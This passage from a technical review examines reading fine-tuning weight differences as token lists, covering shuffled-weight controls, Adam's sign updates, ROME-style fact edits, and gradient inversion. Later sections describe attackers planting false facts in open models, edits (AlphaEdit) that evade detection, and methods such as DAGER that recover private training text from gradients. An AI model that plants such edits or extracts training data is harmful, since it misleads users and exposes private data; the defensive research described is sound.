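| Attention value-output product, left singular vectors | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.116 |
| Attention value-output product, right singular vectors | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| First MLP matrix, singular vectors | 0.075 | 0.069 | 0.119 | 0.116 |
| First MLP matrix, keys | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.156 | 0.126 |
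| Second MLP matrix, singular vectors | 0.073 | 0.069 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
| Second MLP matrix, values | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.163 | 0.153 |

Real weights always score higher than shuffled ones, but often only slightly. The MLP's singular vectors do worse than its individual keys and values, which is discouraging because weight differences are usually read through their singular vectors. Even these small average advantages come from a minority of vectors. When Belrose and colleagues plotted the scores for the attention product, most singular vectors were no more readable than random ones and a few scored much higher, so a paper that prints only its best lists is showing only that minority.

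The last row shows why the control matters. The tuned lens doubles the score of the MLP's values, from 0.080 to 0.163, but it raises the score of shuffled values by slightly more. In Belrose and colleagues' results, the tuned lens widens the gap between real and random weights in five of eight comparisons, although they write that it does so consistently. The table above omits the two comparisons for the attention query-key product because its real scores match those of the value-output product to four decimals under both lenses, which looks like a copying error. In preliminary experiments on larger models, both lenses did poorly.

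Part of the rise for shuffled weights may come from $b_\ell$, which adds the same vector to everything. In a weight difference it should cancel:

$$(v' A_\ell + b_\ell) - (v A_\ell + b_\ell) = (v' - v)\,A_\ell$$

Someone who projects a difference through a tuned lens should use $A_\ell$ alone. They probably don't need to train a new lens for the fine-tuned model. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On chat data, it worked about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna.

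They also tested whether the lists can be used to find neurons that affect the model's output. They switched off the 20 neurons in OPT-125M whose top tokens scored as most toxic. The share of toxic continuations fell from 50 to 43 per cent when they chose the neurons with the logit lens, and to 39 per cent with the tuned lens. The same procedure made no significant difference in four other models, including GPT-2 medium.

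A control by Dar and colleagues is more favourable to vocabulary projection. They took pairs of BERT models (an older type of language model) that differed only in their random seed, projected the weights of both onto the vocabulary, and matched the layers whose projected weights correlated best. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model. Without the projection, the matches looked random. Chance can't explain this difference, so the projected weights contain information that the two models share. But the correlations used the scores of all tokens, while a person reading a token list sees only the top few dozen.

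### Directions that any fine-tune changes

Shuffled weights are too easy a comparison for a fine-tune. A more useful test is whether the weights moved along a direction in $\Delta W$ because of the specific training data, or would have done so with any training on any text.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) makes such a comparison for two small models. It measures how much the 16 strongest singular directions on one side of each weight difference overlap with those of another fine-tune of the same model. Identical sets would score 1.

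| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, two random seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and Wikipedia text | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and shuffled words | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Training on shuffled words reproduces more than half of the overlap that a second run of the same fine-tuning produces in Qwen, and about a fifth in SmolLM2. Both overlaps are far larger than the overlap with random directions, so some of the strongest directions in a weight difference reflect the base model and the training procedure more than the content of the new texts. Their token lists could be readable but give no information about the fine-tune. One way to catch this is to fine-tune the same base model on unrelated text, project that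 weight difference onto the vocabulary too, and discount tokens that appear in both sets of lists. The overlaps are between directions, not tokens, so they don't show how many tokens a reader would have to discount.

The same source compares a model trained with DPO to one trained on swapped preferences. Their overlap was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two seeds of the original training. The algebra makes this less surprising. If training in the opposite direction produced exactly $-\Delta W$, then

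$$-\Delta W = \sum_j \sigma_j\,(-a_j)^{\top} b_j$$

and the output directions $b_j$ would be the same. A reader who sees *polite* at one end of a write-side list and *rude* at the other can't tell from that list which of them the training encouraged. To find out, they need the input direction as well, and some idea of whether typical inputs point along it or against it.

### Why the exact inverse gives worse lists

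For read-side vectors, Dar and colleagues multiply by the embedding matrix itself where the algebra calls for an inverse. Take a hidden vector $x$ and a key $y$. If $E$ is the embedding matrix, written like $W_U$ with one column per token, and $E^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse, then

$$x \cdot y = (xE)\,(E^{+} y^{\top})$$

Multiplying the hidden vector's token scores by the key's token scores gives the exact dot product of the two vectors only if all 50,257 scores are kept. In practice, people read far fewer.

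Dar and colleagues therefore asked for a matrix $E'$ that still works when both lists are short:

$$\text{keep}_k(xE)\cdot\text{keep}_k(E' y^{\top}) \approx x \cdot y$$

where $\text{keep}_k$ retains the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. For random vectors in GPT-2 medium and a $k$ of 1,000, the transpose $E^{\top}$ scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. They describe the score as a cosine similarity between the true and truncated products of each pair, averaged over pairs. Since these products are single numbers, the score as described can only record whether their signs agree.

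The singular vectors of the matrix suggest why the exact inverse fails. Write $E = \sum_j s_j\,c_j^{\top} t_j$, where each $c_j$ is a direction inside the model and each $t_j$ a pattern of scores over the vocabulary. The two ways of reading a key are then

$$y E = \sum_j s_j\,(y \cdot c_j)\,t_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad (E^{+}y^{\top})^{\top} = \sum_j \frac{1}{s_j}\,(y \cdot c_j)\,t_j$$

The transpose emphasises the directions in which token vectors differ most, and the inverse emphasises those in which they differ least. If a key points in exactly the same direction as the hidden vector, the two have the same top tokens with the transpose but may share none with the inverse. In that case, the truncated product is close to zero despite the perfect match.

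For short lists of 10 to 500 tokens, the transpose did better than the pseudo-inverse for random vectors and MLP values, and about equally well for hidden vectors. At larger $k$, the pseudo-inverse did better. GPT-2 large was an exception, where the pseudo-inverse did better at most settings but its scores varied erratically. The test supports using the transpose for lists short enough to read, at least in the smaller GPT-2 models. It measures whether truncated lists preserve dot products, so a list can pass even if its words have nothing in common.

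The factor $s_j$ in the transpose also appears in the ordinary projection, so it affects write-side lists too. Any vector with a component along a strong direction $c_j$ picks up that direction's tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that in one of the three models it examines, the singular vectors of the output matrix already form readable groups, including formal specification and software engineering vocabulary. A vector with even a small component along one of these directions would have a themed list whatever its function.

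Changes along weak directions, by contrast, hardly show up in a list of top tokens. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) altered the part of the hidden vector along the weakest directions and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. In every model tested, the token scores moved less than under random changes, but the effect on the predictions and the loss was several times as large. A direction is weak when the vocabulary as a whole varies little along it. The few tokens that are likely in a given context may still differ along it, and those tokens determine the prediction. A fine-tune could therefore change a model's output through directions that contribute almost nothing to the list.

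### Wayne, Rooney and Detroit

The unembedding matrix also removes much of the training signal before it reaches any layer, because the backward vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. Godey and Artzi measured a loss of 95 to 99 per cent of the error's norm. This implies that the cosine similarity between the remaining error and the original is between $\sqrt{1 - 0.99^2} = 0.14$ and $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} = 0.31$, which fits the values of 0.1 to 0.3 that they found.

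To see what replaces the lost detail, they took the sentence *John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907.* and examined the surviving coefficients in several sizes of GPT-2. For the target *Wayne*, the strongest coefficient was still on *Wayne*, and those on variants of the word were almost as strong. But the update also reinforced tokens that don't fit a sentence about John Wayne: *Rooney* (from the footballer Wayne Rooney); *Bruce*, *Robin* and *Arkham* (from the Batman comics, whose hero is Bruce Wayne); and *Detroit* and *Michigan* (Wayne is also a suburb of Detroit).

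When the target was *May*, the update reinforced other months, which suit the context. It also reinforced *Might*, *Shall* and *Must*, as if *May* were a verb, and *Mayhem* and *Maya*, which resemble it only in spelling. When the target was *1907*, the update reinforced nearby years and fragments such as *metry*.

As with *Madrid* in the three-token example, *Detroit* gains because its token vector already resembled the target's, not because the model has learned that John Wayne is connected to the city. A vocabulary projection probably exaggerates the effect, because it also multiplies each surviving pattern $t_j$ by $s_j^2$.

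Ten related tokens in a list count as fewer than ten observations, because a direction close to one of them will usually be close to the others. In the fine-tune that made Gemma choose safer options, the several words for lowering and reducing probably amount to a single finding, that the added vector points towards that part of the vocabulary. This is still some evidence, because the geometry of the token vectors doesn't explain why the added vector points there instead of towards, say, words for fruit.

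For single facts, a control that takes little compute is to project the target's own unembedding vector onto the vocabulary and compare the resulting list with the update's list. If *France* ranks the same in the list for a step towards *Paris* as in the list for the *Paris* vector, it is no evidence that the step changed anything beyond its target. Only words that rank higher in the update's list than in the vector's list could be such evidence.

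### The first step with Adam

The clean account of a gradient step as a sum of outer products assumes plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, here called $m$ and $q$, and updates the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{q} + \epsilon}$$

On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting the averages at zero, $m$ is the gradient $g$ and $q$ is $g^2$. The fraction is then $g/(|g| + \epsilon)$, which is practically the sign of $g$ because $\epsilon$ is tiny. Every weight whose gradient is well above $\epsilon$ in magnitude therefore moves by the same amount, up or down.

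If the gradient comes from a single token position, its sign still has rank one:

$$\text{sign}(x^{\top}\delta) = \text{sign}(x)^{\top}\,\text{sign}(\delta)$$

But the weights would now contain the signs of the two vectors, whereas plain gradient descent would have left the vectors themselves. For a long vector whose entries follow a bell curve, the cosine similarity between the vector and its signs is about 0.80, so the top tokens should be mostly the same. The similarity is lower for vectors with a few very large entries. For example, an input with one entry of 100 and 767 entries of size 1 has a similarity of only 0.30 to its signs. Such inputs occur in Pythia 12B, where Belrose and colleagues found two dimensions that dominate the hidden vectors from layer 4 on.

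Taking signs also removes the differences in gradient length between neurons. In the Messi example, the longest neuron gradients were over a thousand times longer than the shortest, and the shortest had meaningless token lists. After one sign step, nearly all the neurons would have changed by the same length, so sorting them by length would no longer help.

With more than one position, the rank can rise sharply. Take a gradient that is the sum of two outer products, and its sign:

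$$\begin{pmatrix}6\\4\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -3 & -5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 3 & 1\\ 3 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -3\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient has rank two and singular values of about 6.6 and 3.6, so the stronger direction holds 77 per cent of its energy. The sign matrix has rank three and singular values of 2, 2 and 1. Its two strongest directions are tied, so any rotation of them is an equally valid pair, and the token lists read from them are arbitrary. The same staircase pattern can be built at any size, so a rank-two gradient with 768 rows and columns can have a sign matrix of rank 768.

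Real batches contain thousands of token positions, so this is the normal case. Adam can therefore give a weight difference a high rank even when the gradients have few directions. LoRA keeps its low rank because Adam updates the two thin matrices separately. However, LoRA training normally starts with $A$ random and $B$ at zero. $A$ has no gradient while $B$ is zero, so the read side of the update is still entirely random after the first step. Later steps change $A$, but its token lists may still partly reflect the random start.

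### Thousands of steps

Even with plain gradient descent, a finished weight difference is a long sum:

$$\Delta W = -\sum_{s}\eta_s \sum_i x_{s,i}^{\top}\,\delta_{s,i}$$

where $s$ counts the steps and $i$ the token positions in each batch. The vectors in this sum don't stay comparable. The input $x$ to a layer changes as training alters the layers below, and the backward vector $\delta$ changes with the layers above. And because the coefficients in the backward vector shrink as the model becomes confident in a target, things the model learned quickly stop adding to $\Delta W$ early on, however often they appear in the data.

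Accumulation can also reveal a component common to all steps that is far too small to notice in any single one. Suppose each step contains a random part of length 1 and a common part of length 0.01. Over 10,000 steps, the common parts add up to 100. The random parts mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps and also reaches about 100. If that sum is spread evenly over a 768 by 768 matrix, its strongest singular direction has a length of only about 7, and the common part stands out clearly.

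A fact that occurs in 20 of those steps, each time with a length of 1 and in the same direction, would add up to a length of 20. It would also be visible above the noise, but much smaller than the common part. This suggests that the first singular vectors of a fine-tune will tend to show what all its texts share, such as format, style or general subject, and that particular facts will appear further down, if at all.

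The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the fact always has the same inputs and backward vector, and that the model doesn't learn it after the first few occurrences. It also assumes that noise is evenly spread, but the overlap between fine-tunes on unrelated texts suggests that much of the noise is concentrated in a limited set of directions, where it could hide a fact much more easily.

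Adam changes these proportions again, because how consistently a gradient keeps its sign matters more than how large it is. Over many steps, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by almost the full learning rate each time, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves much less. If full fine-tuning uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, $\Delta W$ also contains a small copy of the base weights with the sign reversed. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay setting of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the copy is 0.1 per cent of the original weights. Its token lists would rank tokens in the reverse of the base model's order.

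### Splitting a vector that mixes several meanings

Even a noise-free vector can be hard to read if it serves several purposes, because one token list has to cover them all. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method for separating these purposes. It uses a neuron's weight vector and the unembedding matrix, without running any text through the model.

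The method relies on kurtosis, which measures how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. If one token out of 100 scores 10 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. Avrahamy and colleagues checked the measure against neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding a single concept. In Llama-2-7B, the typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers.

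Given a neuron's vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a nearby vector $v$ whose token scores $z = vW_U$ have a high kurtosis, by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The cosine term keeps $v$ close to the neuron. After finding one such vector, called a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, 50 times in all. It also masks under-trained tokens with extreme vectors, which would otherwise attract the search.

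Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel and wrote texts that did or didn't match the description. Depending on the layer, the matching texts activated the neuron more strongly than the non-matching ones for 46 to 71 per cent of ROTATE's channels. The figures were 33 to 49 per cent for sparse autoencoder features and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline. The descriptions drew on texts that activated the channel as well as on its top tokens, so these results don't measure the token lists alone. The researchers also chose layers that align well with the vocabulary.

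One baseline takes the top tokens of the neuron's ordinary projection, masks them, takes the next group, and so on, much as a patient human reader would. On Gemma it performed no better than chance, so reading further down a single list does not seem to separate a neuron's meanings.

They then removed individual channels from the neurons. A neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on texts that best matched the removed channel and hardly changed on other texts. The drop is partly a result of the test's design, because each text is assigned to the channel it matches best, and removing that channel is bound to lower the activation. The lack of change on other texts is better evidence that the channels are separate.

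Avrahamy and colleagues apply ROTATE to the weights of finished models and don't appear to have tried it on weight differences. It could be applied to them, because a singular vector of $\Delta W$ has the same length as a neuron's vector. It could be especially useful because singular vectors can blend things the model learned separately. But the search favors readable directions, and with 50 attempts it may well find some near any vector, including one that is mostly noise. A fair test would run ROTATE on shuffled weight differences and on weight differences from fine-tuning the same model on unrelated text, then count how many equally readable channels appear in those.

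## Experiments on single facts: writing a token into the weights and reading it back

If a training step stores a new answer by adding its token vector to an MLP, it should be possible to skip the training and add the vector by hand. It should also be possible to find the new answer in the weights of a model that someone else has edited, and researchers have tried both.

### Forward pass shifting

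Katz and colleagues tested the first idea with a method they call forward pass shifting:

1. Choose the second MLP matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, of one layer.
2. Run the prompt through the model once and record $a$, the firing strengths of that layer's neurons at the last token. This is the input to $W_{\text{out}}$.
3. Look up $u_t$, the unembedding vector of the new answer. If the answer has several tokens, take the first.
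4. Add the outer product of the two, scaled by a learning rate:

$$W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow W_{\text{out}} + \eta\,a^{\top}u_t$$

Forward pass shifting uses no loss and no backward pass. A real gradient step would add $-\eta\,a^{\top}\delta$ at this position, where $\delta$ also contains the vectors of the tokens the model had predicted. Forward pass shifting keeps only the target's vector and leaves out the corrections from the layers above, the other positions in the prompt, and the imprint on the first matrix.

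On the prompt used for the edit, the edited layer's output moves by $\eta\lVert a\rVert^2 u_t$. This directly raises the target's score, so almost any edit should succeed on its own prompt if $\eta$ is large enough, which makes the effect on other prompts a better test.

Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 single edits from CounterFact on GPT-2 XL. Efficacy is the percentage of edited prompts that the model completes with the new answer, and paraphrase is the same percentage for reworded prompts. Neighbourhood is the percentage of similar prompts, which the edit should not affect, that the model answers correctly. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

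| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shifting, layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |

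(ROME and MEMIT compute a weight change for a chosen fact, in one layer and several layers respectively. MEND trains a separate network to produce the change.)

Forward pass shifting has almost the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer. Both nearly always change the answer to the edited prompt, carry over to fewer than half of the rewordings, and destroy about half of the correct answers to neighbouring prompts. ROME is equally effective on the edited prompt, but it carries over to far more rewordings and barely affects neighbouring prompts. Writing the target token's vector by hand is therefore enough to reproduce most of the effect of a gradient step, including its faults. This is better evidence for the write-side account of a gradient than any token list.

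The comparison makes forward pass shifting look a little better than it is. Katz and colleagues chose layer 35 and a learning rate of 0.24 because these gave the best results on this same benchmark. They also describe the method as tied with ROME for the best efficacy, but only after excluding methods with a fluency score below 620. That cutoff removes fine-tuning of layer 35, which scored 618.5, and keeps forward pass shifting, which scored 622.5.

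In a smaller test on 50 prompts, they looked for the lowest learning rate at which each edit succeeded. This rate varied less for forward pass shifting than for a plain gradient step, perhaps because a token vector's length, unlike a gradient's, doesn't depend on the layer or the prompt. At those rates, forward pass shifting raised perplexity less than gradient steps did in the earlier layers and about as much in the later ones.

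### Changing an output without changing a fact

The paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are both low because, whatever another prompt is about, the edit moves the layer's output by $\eta\,(a' \cdot a)\,u_t$, where $a'$ is the vector of that prompt's firing strengths.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. One fires at 3 on any prompt that ends in *plays for*, and the other fires at 1 on any prompt about Messi. For *Lionel Messi plays for*, $a$ is (3, 1) and $a \cdot a$ is 10. *Luis Suárez plays for* gives (3, 0), whose dot product with $a$ is 9, so it gets 90 per cent of the push towards *Paris* that the Messi prompt gets. *The team that Messi belongs to is* gives (0, 1), whose dot product with $a$ is 1, so it gets only 10 per cent, which means the edit has mostly taught the model to complete *plays for* with *Paris*.

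Katz and colleagues attribute the low neighbourhood score to activation patterns that similar prompts share. They also warn that their results may conflate editing with "output shifting". If an edit replaced one fact about Messi, the model's answer would change however the question was worded, and its answers about other players would stay the same. Forward pass shifting changes the output after a certain kind of sentence, which is easier than replacing a fact.

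The same caution applies to gradients. A backward vector's token list can show that a step promotes *Paris*, but not how widely it does so across contexts, because that depends on the read side.

### How ROME chooses its two vectors

ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, also adds a single outer product to one $W_{\text{out}}$. But it makes the change at the last token of the subject, in a middle layer, instead of at the end of the prompt, and it chooses both vectors more carefully.

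For the write side, ROME runs an optimisation to find an MLP output $v$ at the subject that leads the later layers to produce the new answer. For the read side, it takes the firing strengths $k$ at the subject and corrects them for what the neurons do on ordinary text. If $C$ is the average of $k_i^{\top}k_i$ over many ordinary tokens, the update is

$$\Delta W = \frac{C^{-1}k^{\top}\,(v - k\,W_{\text{out}})}{k\,C^{-1}k^{\top}}$$

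Multiplying the update by $k$ on the left gives $v - k\,W_{\text{out}}$, so the layer's output at the subject becomes exactly $v$. For any other input $k'$, the output changes by $k'C^{-1}k^{\top} / k\,C^{-1}k^{\top}$ times that difference.

The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of neurons that fire often. In the two-neuron example, suppose the average squared activity is 9 for the *plays for* neuron and 0.1 for the Messi neuron, and the two are uncorrelated. The read side then points along (1/3, 10) instead of (3, 1). Suárez now gets 9 per cent of the push instead of 90, and the reworded sentence about Messi gets 91 per cent instead of 10. Reading at the subject should help further, since any paraphrase has to mention Messi.

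ROME is the better method, but its weight change is harder in principle to read as tokens. Forward pass shifting writes the target's own token vector, so a vocabulary projection of the change is bound to show the target. ROME's $v$ only has to produce the target after attention has carried $v$ from the subject to the end of the prompt and later layers have processed it, so $v$ doesn't have to resemble the vector for *Paris*.

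ROME's perplexity averaged 137 across edits, with a standard deviation of 786, so most edits probably did little harm and a few severely damaged the model.

### Inferring an edit from the edited weights

Editing a fact takes little compute and can require only one example. Someone could therefore download an open model, plant a false claim or a bias in it, and publish it again. Earlier detection methods check a list of suspect facts, which a defender is unlikely to have. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume the defender has only the edited model, without the prompt, the answer or the original copy of the changed matrix.

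This is harder than reading a weight difference because the base model isn't available, and the edit is one rank-one term added to a full matrix. With the base model, a single subtraction would recover ROME's outer product exactly, and restoring the old matrix would undo the edit.

Youssef and colleagues find the new answer with EditScope, a trained decoder. They made hundreds of ROME edits and kept the edited matrices. They inserted 600 of these into the model, one at a time, and trained another part of the model to output each edit's new answer. The input was always the same five new tokens with random embeddings, so the model could produce the right answer only by using the matrix. They then tested the decoder on matrices from other edits, including some for 11 relations (kinds of fact) that were absent from the training data.

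| Editing method | Model | Accuracy, familiar relations | Accuracy, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J 6B | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

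The accuracy for new relations is impressive, but many of the test answers may have appeared in the decoder's training data, since several CounterFact relations have cities or countries as their answers. Accuracy was slightly lower on a second dataset, which has more varied relations and longer answers.

These results show that the edited matrix contains enough information to identify the new answer, but not that it stores the answer as that answer's token vector. If ROME wrote each answer in some other consistent code, a decoder could learn it from 600 examples. A vocabulary projection needs no examples, whereas EditScope needs hundreds of edits made with the same method in the same layers, so a defender would first have to work out which method the attacker used.

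EditScope's results by layer suggest that the code is not completely arbitrary. The method worked best when the researchers trained the edited layer or an earlier one, and worse as they trained layers further above it. In the successful runs on sequential models such as GPT-2 XL, the unembedding matrix and the layers after the edit were unchanged. The training probably taught the model to produce an input that triggers the edit, and the later layers then turned the result into the answer. If so, the edit writes something that the model can already decode, although perhaps not by direct comparison with token vectors.

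Youssef and colleagues do not report the obvious test of projecting the edited matrix's strongest singular vectors onto the vocabulary and looking for the new answer. The test would be easiest in GPT-2 XL, where the strongest rank-one piece of the edited matrix was almost the same as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between their rows. In GPT-J the similarity was 0.77. In Llama 3 it was 0.20 for the strongest piece and 0.37 for the second, so anyone running the test there would have to look through several mixed directions.

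The researchers also tried to identify the relation each edit concerned, such as a person's employer or birthplace. They compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a linear classifier on them. It chose the right one of 30 relations 65 per cent of the time for GPT-2 XL, 57 per cent for GPT-J and 27 per cent for Llama 3, against about 4 per cent for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from information about the answer, since an edit that writes a company name is more likely to concern an employer than a birthplace.

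### Removing an edit without the original matrix

If an edit dominates the strongest singular directions of a matrix, removing those directions should remove the edit. Youssef and colleagues replaced the edited matrix $W'$ with what remains after its top $k$ pairs are gone:

$$\tilde{W} = \sum_{j > k} \sigma_j\,a_j^{\top}b_j$$

This method, called a bottom-rank approximation, requires no training and no knowledge of the edit. In a test on 310 ROME edits, a result counted as restored if the next token matched the unedited model's output, and as still edited if it was the planted answer.

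| Model | Restored, $k = 1$ | Best restored | $k$ at best | Still edited at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% | 11 | 1% |
| GPT-J 6B | 32% | 80% | 14 | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% | 15 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% | 13 | 26% |

After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place the headquarters of the Greek army in Glasgow, removing 11 directions restored the original answer, *Athens, Greece*. In Qwen, removing 13 directions did not erase an edit that attributed the BMW 5 Series to Nissan. In general, removing the planted answer was easier than recovering the original one. The best $k$ differed between models, and the researchers found it by checking the answers, which a defender could not do.

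Edited Llama 3 models scored about the same on six standard tests before and after the removal of strong directions, although removing such directions from a healthy matrix might be expected to damage the model. The removal also brought predictions for the edited prompts much closer to the original ones. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell from 6.0 to 0.01 in GPT-2 XL and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen.

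The method depends on the edit being unusually strong. In the GPT models, ROME also pushes more than 80 per cent of the neurons' values in the same direction. In GPT-2 XL, this raised the average cosine similarity between pairs of values from about 0.0001 to between 0.006 and 0.018, enough to identify the edited layer without a decoder. In Llama 3, about half of the values moved in each direction, and the similarity did not rise noticeably.

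AlphaEdit makes less conspicuous edits by restricting each change to directions that should not disturb the model's existing knowledge. EditScope almost never found the new answers, and reversing the edits required removing 475 directions from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. But AlphaEdit also changed the models' answers, so a fact can be in the weights and control the output without standing out in the strongest singular vectors. Someone reading a fine-tune through token lists could miss such a fact, because people usually start with those vectors and stop after a few dozen.

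### Recovering the training text from a gradient

EditScope looks for the answer an update writes, whereas gradient inversion looks for the text that produced the update, which belongs to the read side. The privacy problem behind gradient inversion comes from federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train a shared model without sharing their data. Each party computes a gradient on its own texts and sends only the gradient to a server.

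Early attacks started from random data and adjusted it until its gradient matched the one the server had received. This works less well for text than for images because tokens are discrete. According to *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025), versions of these attacks adapted to language models could recover tokens but could not reliably restore their order.

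*DAGER* (2024) introduced an exact method based on the outer-product formula. Every column of the gradient $G = \sum_i x_i^{\top}\delta_i$ is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs $x_i$. If the batch has fewer tokens than the model's width $d$, and the backward vectors are linearly independent, the columns span the same space as the inputs. In the first attention layer, each input is the embedding of a token at a position, which anyone with the model can compute. One can therefore test whether each vocabulary token's embedding lies in that space.

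Suppose the width is three, the batch contains two tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their backward vectors are (2, 1) and (1, −1). The gradient is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

In both columns, the third number is the sum of the first two, and the same is true of the embeddings of the two real tokens. It is not true of a third token with the embedding (1, 1, 0), so that token was not in the batch. In practice, DAGER allows for rounding errors by accepting any embedding whose distance from the space is below a threshold.

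This first test recovers the tokens but not the sentences they form. To recover the sentences, DAGER uses the second attention layer, whose input at each position depends on all the tokens up to it. It extends each candidate sentence one token at a time and keeps the extensions whose second-layer input also lies in the space of that layer's gradient. With 32 sentences and 391 tokens in GPT-2, the first test cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to under 300, and the second left only the 32 correct ones.

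A vocabulary projection always produces a list of tokens, even from noise, but DAGER's test can reject every token. DAGER's test also recovers the words of the prompt, whereas the read-side lists in the Messi example mostly showed the model's next-word predictions.

Most of DAGER's experiments used a classification loss on short texts, including film reviews, so the targets were labels rather than words. DAGER still recovered the reviews. This supports half of the earlier explanation for Dar and colleagues' film-review classifier, namely that the read side receives the content of the texts even when the loss gives the write side no target token.

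### When gradient inversion fails

The test stops working when the batch has about as many tokens as the model's width. The columns then span the whole space, and every token passes. The results on film reviews show how abrupt this is (the figures are roughly the percentage of words recovered):

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2, width 768 | Llama 2 7B, width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
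| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

A larger model therefore reveals more about its training batch. But 32 texts of 512 tokens each total 16,384 tokens, four times the width of Llama 2 7B. For models such as BERT, which read a text in both directions, DAGER can't build sentences from left to right, and recovery was already incomplete with eight texts.

Li and Li (2026) tried to get past this limit in *SOMP*. Their method uses the separate gradients of the attention heads to shortlist tokens, then assembles candidate sentences, favoring fluent ones. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and picks a small set whose weighted sum best matches the observed gradient. In an example with four film reviews, DAGER replaced *choreography* in one review with *money*, apparently taken from another, while the new method kept the two reviews separate. Li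 and Li report that their method still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128, but exact recovery is not guaranteed. Because the method favors fluent sentences, fluency is no evidence that a recovered sentence was in the batch.

One of DAGER's experiments comes close to reading a weight difference. It uses a common form of federated learning in which each party takes several training steps and sends the result instead of a single gradient. After 40 steps (ten passes through 16 reviews in batches of four), DAGER recovered 95 per cent of the words. With a learning rate five times higher, it recovered 84 per cent. The first layer's inputs are token embeddings, which probably changed little over so few steps, so each step added columns from nearly the same space.

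A typical fine-tune differs in two ways that matter here. It uses far more tokens than the model's width, and it usually uses Adam, whose first step keeps little more than the sign of each entry. In the example above, the signs of the gradient are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The third number in the first column is no longer the sum of the other two, and neither real token passes the test.

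## Blind tests: identifying a whole fine-tune from its weights

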